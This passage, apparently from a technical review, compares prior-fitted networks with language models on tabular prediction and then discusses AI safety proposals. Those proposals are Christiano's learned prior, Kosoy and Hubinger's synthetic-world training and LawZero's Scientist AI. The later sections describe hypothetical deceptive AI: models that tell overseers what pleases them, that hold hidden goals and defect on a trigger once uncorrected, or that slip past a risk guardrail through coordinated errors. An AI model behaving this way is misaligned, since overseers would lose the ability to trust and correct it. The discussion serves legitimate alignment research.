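Tabular data allows a direct comparison. Qu and colleagues tested TabICLv2 and language models without tools on nine public classification datasets, varying the number of labelled rows. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

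| Labelled rows | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-112B | Claude Opus 4.6 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48.2 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 49.2 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| 64 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 65.9 |

Claude was slightly more accurate than the PFN, TabICLv2, with eight rows and clearly less accurate with 16. Going from eight to 64 rows raised TabICLv2's accuracy by 14.4 points and Claude's by 7.0, even though TabICLv2 had never trained on fewer than about 300 labelled rows. Claude's lead at eight rows is weak evidence, since it is only 2.1 points on nine datasets, and Claude may have seen some of these datasets in training.

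Language models should still do well with very few rows, because they can use column names. Suppose one column records whether a patient smokes, and the label is lung disease. Most PFNs receive the values but not the column name, so until they see some rows, they assign equal probability to smoking raising or lowering the risk. A language model that reads the name might start with odds of 19 to 1 that smoking raises the risk.

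The number of rows that the column name replaces depends on how clear the pattern is. If 60 per cent of rows fit the true direction and 40 per cent don't, each row that fits multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each of the others divides them by 1.5. A Bayesian without the column name then needs about 36 rows to reach odds of 19 to 1. If 90 per cent of rows fit, two rows are enough. World knowledge therefore helps most when data are few and the signal is weak. But it can mislead the language model if someone coded the column backwards, with 1 for non-smokers. The model then needs about 36 rows of the noisier data to get back to even odds.

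This advantage extends further on tables with a lot of text. *TabGemma* (2025) adapts a language model to tables and tests it on datasets with meaningful text, using 128 to 8,192 rows. The model beat the other methods by a clear margin on classification when data were scarce. On numerical targets, it kept up until about 1,024 rows and then fell behind.

Many numerical columns have the opposite effect. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 whole tables in a single prompt, without tools, and compared it with eight classical methods. Claude averaged 0.42 on 11 datasets, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the most common class and 1 means matching the best classical method. They ruled out several popular explanations for this gap. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. When they hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns, Claude usually found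 and copied it, so it can read a wide table.

Claude's accuracy depended on how many columns it had to combine. Garnelo and Czarnecki took simple problems with two columns and rewrote them with up to 64, each a mixture of the original two. As columns were added, Claude's accuracy fell quickly, while the classical methods did as well as before or better. Claude's predictions closely matched those of simple methods that copy the labels of nearby points when there were two columns, but matched none of 252 classical models well when there were many, and the cause is still unknown. The study included no PFN and used a model that Anthropic has since replaced. An agent that can run code could avoid the problem by training a classifier or calling a PFN.

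A PFN can also do worse than a language model on purely numerical data if its prior is too narrow. LC-PFN (2023) is trained on simulated learning curves with typical shapes, such as power laws, and predicts how a neural network's training will continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared it with language models on 282 forecasts of real training runs. Given only the curve so far, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.709 and LC-PFN 0.626, where higher is better, a statistically significant difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.611, about the same as LC-PFN. A few closely related examples helped more than either kind of prior. A nearest-neighbour method with access to other runs from the same experiment scored 0.847 on a slightly larger set.

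### When the model may have seen the answers

Pretraining on web text makes all these comparisons harder to interpret, because the training text may contain the test data. Garnelo and Czarnecki checked for this by removing every row of one class from the prompt and asking for predictions on those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt never predicts a class it hasn't seen, so its accuracy should be zero, as it was for all eight classical methods. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on the well-known iris and breast cancer datasets.

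Memorisation can make a weak method look strong. Tabula-8B is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on about four million tables from the web. Its developers reported gains of 5 to 15 percentage points over TabPFN and the tree method XGBoost when few labelled rows were available. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) compared Tabula-8B with always guessing the most common class on 165 datasets. The median gain over this baseline was 2.5 points on datasets with two classes and −0.3 points on those with more. On a stroke dataset, Tabula-8B was 94.9 per cent accurate, the same as guessing "no stroke" every time.

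Tabula-8B did much better at predicting which quarter of the range a number falls in, with a median gain of 32.6 points, but many of the best results came from stock prices, where the answer can be worked out from other columns. Gorla and Puduppully also found entire test sets in the training data. A version of Llama 3 trained on general instructions without tables reached 92.2 per cent of Tabula-8B's performance on the ordinary classification tasks.

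In forecasting, this problem is called look-ahead bias. When a model is asked to predict a past event, the outcome may already be in its training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found in *The Memorization Problem* that language models could recall exact economic and financial figures from before their training cutoff. Telling the models to use only information from before a certain date did not prevent this, and neither did hiding names and dates, because the models inferred them from context. Prompting therefore gives limited control over a web-trained model, since an instruction to ignore a fact does not remove it from the weights.

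Some of the models' forecasting skill is real. *Discussion: A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, a set of conference slides from 2026, summarises a test that estimates how likely each prompt is to have been in the training data and checks whether forecasts are better when that likelihood is high. A one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood made the model's signal about 32 per cent stronger for stock returns after news headlines and 12 per cent stronger for company investment after earnings calls. Neither effect was significant for events after the training cutoff, although the model's signal could still predict those outcomes.

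A PFN trained only on synthetic data cannot have memorised any real outcome, which Müller and colleagues list among the method's main advantages. It can therefore be tested fairly on data from any year. Three limits apply:

- The guarantee covers the weights but not the context. In *ForecastGym*, search tools that were supposed to exclude later pages let some final scores through, and Gemini then beat every honest forecast, including the market's. A column recorded after the outcome would help a PFN in the same way.
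- The guarantee doesn't cover models that also train on real tables. Qu and colleagues suspect that leakage may explain part of TabDPT's strong results on numerical targets.
- Designers may still have tuned the generator's settings on public benchmarks, as described earlier. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) looks for this by giving TabPFN unusual tasks that resemble neither its training data nor the standard benchmarks.

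If the generator is private, outsiders also have to take the company's word that the training data were synthetic.

### Teaching a language model a Bayesian rule

A language model can also be trained on synthetic examples from an explicit prior after its web training. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using simulated users who choose flights. Each user has a hidden weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers.

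An exact Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every combination of weights. If a user picks a flight that is both the cheapest and the shortest, the assistant can't yet determine which feature mattered, so its next recommendation may be wrong. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to imitate this assistant, including its mistakes, and another to give the user's true choice.

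In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested both copies of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The copy trained on the Bayesian assistant matched the assistant's recommendation 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the copy trained on true choices. The original model was close to the 33 per cent expected by chance. This measure favours the first copy, which was trained to agree with the assistant.

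PFNs train on true labels and learn the correct probabilities with enough simulated data, so the Bayesian teacher's advantage is probably that it needs fewer examples. A user's true choice in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the teacher's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far.

Because the simulated task has an explicit prior, Tsvilodub and colleagues could also compare the network's internal estimates of the user's preferences with the exact posterior. They read these estimates from the middle layers and found that they were closer to the posterior in the copy with the Bayesian teacher. Transplanting that copy's estimates into the other copy made the other copy's recommendations more Bayesian, but still less so than the first copy's. So an explicit prior can make part of a web-trained model easier to inspect, at least for the task the prior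 describes.

Imitation training needs a good teacher, but validation loss measures how well a student copies its teacher, not how good the teacher is. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that also chooses which questions to ask. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 70B replaced the Bayesian teacher and succeeded in only 7.8 per cent of film-recommendation episodes. The students trained to imitate Llama nevertheless had the lowest validation loss of all, because Llama's behaviour was the easiest to predict.

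### Choosing between them

For ordinary tables, the number of labelled rows and the meaning of the columns are the best guides to which model to use. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review, likewise finds that language models are strongest when labels are extremely scarce, and that tabular foundation models are strongest on small and medium tables whose new rows resemble the old ones. On other tables, tree methods are often as good or better. Qu and colleagues at NVIDIA also list very large tables and new groups as remaining weaknesses of Kumo Tabular.

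| Feature of the problem | First choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about ten labelled rows, with informative column names | Language model |
| At least 16 labelled rows, mostly numbers | PFN |
| Few rows with a lot of text in the cells | Language model adapted to tables |
| Evidence in documents or news | Language model with search |
| Testing a method on past events | PFN trained only on synthetic data |
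| Assumptions that outsiders must be able to check | PFN with a public generator |
| A short list of known assumptions and a single dataset | Language model that writes and runs Bayesian code |
| Very large tables, or new rows from a different group | Test PFNs against tree methods |

Some problems fit more than one row of the table. A hospital that has eight patients and must justify its assumptions would benefit from a language model's medical knowledge but could not show an auditor where the model's forecasts came from. It could instead use the language model to draft a prior for a simple Bayesian model, have doctors correct it, and publish the corrected prior. People could then dispute the knowledge in the prior before seeing any forecasts.

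## Proposals to use explicit priors for safer AI

The tests described so far compare forecasts with outcomes or with a known posterior. Some alignment researchers worry about questions where neither comparison is possible, such as whether an AI system's plan has a flaw that no human would notice. On such questions, a learner's inductive bias can determine its answer.

### Christiano's case for a better prior

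The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that the implicit prior of neural networks is a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, divides the argument into two parts.

The first part concerns a network trained to answer questions, including some that people can't check. A rule of giving the accurate answer would fit the training data, but so would a rule of giving whatever answer looks best to the people overseeing the training. Neural networks tend to favour simple rules, and Christiano thinks the second rule may be simpler because it involves only information that people can verify.

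As with hidden confounding, no number of examples can change the odds between two rules that give the same answer to every question people can check. Suppose one rule gives accurate answers, the other gives answers that please people, and the prior halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its description. If the accurate rule is 10 bits longer, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the pleasing rule. Only a different prior or a new way of checking can change them.

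The second problem is that a network might end up with a simple goal of its own and predict well only because doing so serves that goal. It could then stop predicting well once it expects no further correction. Christiano attributes both problems to the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs".

His proposed remedy, "learning the prior", looks for a text z that describes background facts, trends and rules of thumb. Ideally, z is the text people would find most probable if they could read the entire training dataset. In outline, it works as follows:

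1. People rate how plausible various texts are, and a network learns to imitate the ratings.
2. People predict individual labels on the assumption that a given text is true, and a network learns to imitate these predictions.
3. A search finds the text with the highest value of log p(z) + Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z), where the sum runs over the training examples.
4. People use this text to predict a random sample of the new cases, and a final network imitates them on the rest.

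The networks imitate people only on cases like the ones in their random samples. What is learned from old data is applied to new data through z, which people can read. The data can outweigh people's first impressions of which text is plausible. Suppose people find text A 100 times as plausible as text B, but B makes each of 1,000 training labels 1 per cent more probable. B is then favoured by about 210 to 1, because 1.01^1000 is roughly 21,000.

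Unlike a PFN's prior, Christiano's consists of human judgements that nobody writes out in full, so the method depends on how well a network imitates them. The search in step 3 makes good imitation harder because it picks the text with the highest score, which may be one that the network scores too highly and that is very different from the texts people judged.

The size of z is a more basic difficulty. A few pages of background can't support predictions much better than a careful human's. A whole library could, but people couldn't judge how plausible it is without AI systems to summarise or debate its contents. Christiano later came to think that z would have to resemble the structure of the network it was meant to replace, and Geoffrey Irving thought that z would probably end up as a set of network weights. People would then need interpretability tools to read z, which the readable text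 was supposed to make unnecessary. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, thought the direction was right but said that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

### Kosoy and Hubinger on training in synthetic worlds

In early 2021, before Müller and colleagues introduced PFNs, Vanessa Kosoy proposed something much closer to a PFN. She did so in an online exchange with Evan Hubinger about a proposed formal solution to the inner alignment problem, which is the problem of making sure that a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on instead of another goal that also produces good results in training.

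The solution under discussion kept many models, tracked their posterior probabilities, and acted only when they agreed. Hubinger doubted that ordinary training could imitate this, because it produces a single model. Kosoy suggested training a predictor on randomly generated worlds, drawn from a prior over short programs or over networks with random weights. In each world, the predictor could either give a forecast or abstain and ask the user. Abstaining would earn 0, and a forecast would earn

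1 − (1 − δ) × max (pᵢ + ε) / (qᵢ + ε)

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is its true probability, δ and ε are small positive numbers, and the maximum is over the outcomes. Kosoy said that this particular formula was probably not quite right.

With δ = 0.1 and a negligible ε, a perfect forecast earns a reward of 0.1. If a coin lands heads 95 per cent of the time, a forecast of 50 per cent overstates the chance of tails tenfold and earns −8. Under the uniform coin prior, abstaining is best after three heads, because every forecast has a negative expected reward. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected reward of about 0.07, so predicting is worthwhile. The reward penalises uncertainty about the coin's bias but not the randomness of the toss. Calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are available in a simulator but not in real data.

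The current tabular PFNs described earlier are trained with losses that score only forecasts, with no option to abstain, so they don't test Kosoy's whole proposal. They are still relevant to Hubinger's objections.

Hubinger argued that a model could behave well throughout training and defect only on a signal that nobody can produce in training, such as the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. Kosoy replied that a model trained only on random worlds could not tell deployment from training, provided the real world could have come from the same prior. Hubinger agreed that this assumption, called realizability, was the difficulty, and doubted it could hold in practice.

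Evidence from tabular data supports this doubt. Even the generator with the broadest coverage did not cover many of TabArena's classification datasets, and the networks Hülskamp and colleagues trained disagreed much more on real datasets outside the range of their training tables. Real data can therefore often be distinguished from data generated by the prior, although there is no evidence that a tabular model uses the difference to pursue a goal.

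Hubinger said that training isn't guaranteed to produce a model that really optimises the reward. In response, Kosoy proposed measuring the model's performance on simulated worlds and comparing it with the theoretical optimum. If the model almost never fails in simulation, it should rarely fail in a real world drawn from the same prior.

This is a strength of synthetic training, but, as Kosoy acknowledged, the guarantee weakens quickly when the real world is improbable under the prior. Suppose a predictor fails on a share f of simulated worlds, and the real world has prior weight w. The test rules out failure in the real world only if f is below w. For a world that takes 20 bits to describe, w is about one in a million, and it takes about three million simulated worlds without a failure to establish with 95 per cent confidence that f is below w. Each additional 10 bits multiplies the number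 of simulated worlds needed by about a thousand, and any realistic description of our world is far longer than 20 bits. Li and Teng's theorem about universal priors has the same weakness, since the average error can be small even when the error on an improbable process is large.

**Competitiveness.** Hubinger saw "essentially no realistic way" for such training to produce a model that could accomplish things in the world. He noted that successful architectures suit the kinds of data common in our world, and that a general simplicity prior might not favour those kinds of data. Kosoy expected synthetic data to teach a network to learn from fewer real examples, and thought any special property of our world could be added to the prior.

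Kosoy's expectation has largely come true for tables, where networks trained only on synthetic data are among the most accurate models, even on small datasets. But their priors are much more specific than "short programs", which is consistent with both Hubinger's point about architectures and Kosoy's reply. Hubinger's doubt about general capabilities has not been refuted. The Prior-Fitted Language Model predicts Wikipedia worse than ordinary language models do, and no network trained only on synthetic data is nearly as capable as a general assistant.

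Hubinger thought training on synthetic data might improve a model's inductive biases, but expected later training on real data to override the effect. This was too pessimistic about capabilities, because the benefits of training first on cellular automata or brackets lasted through later training on text.

The objection is stronger for safety because the fine-tuned model no longer targets the explicit prior's PPD, so the original simulations can't show that its caution has survived. The experiments with automata and brackets measured perplexity, reasoning and grammar, but none tested whether a learned tendency to abstain lasts. It would be fairly easy to train a small network with Kosoy's reward, fine-tune it on real data, and measure how often it still abstains when it should.

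### The Scientist AI

The best-developed current proposal comes from LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" built around a network that approximates the posterior predictive distribution by averaging over all possible theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., July 2026) adds a formal argument that such a network could make predictions without having goals.

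Their predictor estimates how probable one statement is given another. The evidence comes from real records, most of them text. A step called contextualisation first marks each record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something that someone said. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the predictor treats the truth of the claim as a hidden variable to estimate. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden variables that might account for the records. For every recorded claim, it must include the possibility that the claim is true.

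The target has the same mathematical form as a PFN's, but the two methods use the prior very differently.

| | PFN | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | A program that generates datasets | A broad distribution over causal models, for example one that favours short descriptions |
| Training data | Millions of simulated datasets | One fixed collection of real records |
| Use of real data | As context, after training | In training |
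| Target | The PPD for any dataset given as context | The posterior for one dataset, for any query |
| Link between training and target | Simulated labels follow the PPD, so the log loss is lowest there | The design requires an objective that is lowest at the posterior |

The Scientist AI's prior is an explicit principle rather than a program that critics can run. Its designers don't need to sample worlds from it, and sampling would be of little use for a prior over all causal models that natural language, mathematics and code can express. Without samples, however, they lose the most direct checks available to a PFN designer, who can look at generated datasets before training and test the network on new ones with known answers.

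### What the safety argument assumes

Contextualisation addresses Christiano's first problem by separating "X is true" from "people say X". Christiano feared that a rule about what people would accept is simpler than a rule about the truth. Bengio and colleagues instead assume that facts usually give the shorter explanation, because one fact can account for many statements by different people in different contexts.

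Their assumption is plausible when people have independent access to the fact. If a thousand people separately measure the boiling point of water, the actual boiling point explains their reports better than a thousand unrelated opinions would. But if a thousand people repeat a textbook's mistake, a shared belief explains the reports just as briefly. Which explanation is more probable then depends on other evidence and on the prior. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test, for example by asking matched questions that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim.

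The safety argument also relies on consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor can lower its loss by matching the posterior but not by bringing about a preferred future. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by their performance after deployment.

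Even so, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one that would still make a specified harm too likely when deployed behind a guardrail, a check that withholds answers with a high estimated risk. Their main theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, measured under the distribution from which training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound, R × C, is one in a million. The paper doesn't calculate R or C, but argues that both are small. R should be small because serious, sustained harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and C should be small because nothing in training selects for such underestimates.

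The case for a small R is weakest if errors share a cause. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the predictor underestimates the risk on 20 questions, with a 10 per cent chance of doing so on each. The chance of all 20 errors is one in 10^20 if they are independent, but 10 per cent if a single tendency to underestimate rare events causes them all. Errors in the same direction can occur without any hidden goal. TabPFN-3, for example, consistently underestimated loan defaults. A guardrail with a wide safety margin could tolerate errors that small, but they are a reason to measure how correlated a predictor's errors are before relying on a counting argument.

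The prior also affects what consequence invariance can rule out. The formal version requires a predictor to treat two futures alike if they are interchangeable under the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. The condition forbids a predictor that always steers the number towards 5, because 5 and −5 are mirror images under the prior. It permits steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues say that the condition is therefore only as neutral as the prior.

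Several other assumptions matter:

- Some causal model in the prior is correct, which is the realizability assumption that Kosoy and Hubinger discussed.
- Nobody has engineered the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The exact posterior recognises the relevant dangers. If the records contain too little information about a hazard, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will miss it too.

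The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and lists agentic extensions as a current research direction. The theorem alone would therefore not show that the systems LawZero wants to build next are safe.

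Critics have objected that forecasts can change what they predict. If the predictor ignores its own influence, its forecasts will be wrong whenever people act on them. If it accounts for that influence, it might choose self-fulfilling forecasts. The 2026 design involves estimating what would happen if the system published a given number, then looking for a number that would remain correct once published. For example, if publishing a probability q that a bank will fail raises the real probability to 0.1 + 0.8q, the forecast that remains correct is 0.5. When several forecasts would remain correct, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can audit. But *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem.

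Other critics think the approach will arrive too late to matter, because frontier models improve quickly and are very expensive to match. This problem is harder to avoid because Bengio and colleagues rule out starting the predictor from a pretrained language model. Using the system as a guardrail for other companies' models would partly answer the objection, if a less capable predictor can judge the actions of a more capable agent.

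Another problem is that a network may represent things it doesn't report. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that a Scientist AI may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so people could trust its confident answers. The 2026 paper is more cautious, acknowledging that the network's internal representations could contain beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements, but it argues that exploiting them for harm would still require the rare pattern of coordinated errors.

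### A network that outputs the statistical model

A PFN gives a forecast without showing which process it inferred from the data. In *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)*, the writer Gwern proposes training a language model to write out that process as a program in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. Every Stan model can generate data from its own prior, so training pairs are easy to make. One runs a program to produce a dataset, then trains the language model to recover the program from it.

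Suppose the training collection contains four programs equally often, one for each of the coin priors introduced at the start. Given three heads in three tosses, an ideal network would write each program with its posterior probability:

| Program's assumption about the coin | Probability of three heads | Ideal share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 0.125 | 12% |
| Uniform over θ | 0.250 | 23% |
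| Fair or two-headed, even odds | 0.563 | 52% |
| Beta(20,20) | 0.134 | 13% |

A user who reads the third program can object that coins are rarely two-headed, change the line with that assumption, and run the program again. With an ordinary PFN, the user would have to retrain the network to change the assumption. The user can also check the program against the data with MCMC and standard diagnostics, which can reveal a bad guess by the network.

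The written program is a faithful explanation only if it also makes the forecasts. If a separate network makes them, the program might only imitate its answers. In that case, Gwern suggests replacing the network with the program if the program predicts well. This would make the reasoning readable, but the forecasts would be less accurate whenever no short program fits as well as the network does.

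Different programs can also produce nearly identical data. A bell curve and a slightly heavier-tailed distribution are hard to tell apart in a small sample, and the same model can be written in many ways. Gwern proposes converting programs to a standard form and rewarding any program that fits the data, not just the one that generated it.

The prior over programs would be harder to read than its outputs. It would consist of published models and automatic variations on them, so statisticians' common habits would become assumptions of the network. A designer could count how often each assumption appears in the collection and reweight it, which no one can do for a web corpus. The proposal reports no trained network, so the method's accuracy on real data is unknown.

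### A readable prior and a readable network

A readable prior specifies what a network should predict, but not how the trained weights produce a prediction or what they will do on untested inputs. Hubinger's example of a hidden trigger depends on this difference, because the generator's code and ordinary test results could both look fine despite the trigger. Müller and colleagues point out in their 2025 position paper that PFNs do have one advantage over traditional methods, which is that a single backward pass through the network indicates how much each labelled row influenced a forecast.

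Research on the internals of PFNs is recent. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) trained probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal signals. The probes could recover intermediate results of a calculation, and the paper found that TabPFN builds its answers over several layers. Probes for a formula's coefficients worked within a single fit of TabPFN but failed on a different fit. TabPFN therefore seems to have no fixed internal code for a coefficient, so an auditor couldn't use one probe on every table.

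A successful probe also doesn't prove that the network uses the information. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, 2026) addresses this with a causal study of which parts of TabPFN-2.5 are responsible for particular computations, and describes it as the first such study of a tabular foundation model. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* describes this line of work as preliminary and says it traces the computation to a few attention heads.

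The same paper gives direct evidence that a network's internals are hard to predict from its prior's code. It reports spectral structure, meaning internal patterns organised by frequency, even in a network whose prior was built from decision trees and contained no Gaussian processes or waves.

An explicit prior can make a model's internals easier to study. Researchers know the true coefficients, noise level and causal graph behind every simulated table, so they have correct labels for their probes and can generate as many test cases as they need. For a model trained on web text, researchers usually have such labels only for added synthetic tasks, such as the flight choices that Tsvilodub and colleagues used.
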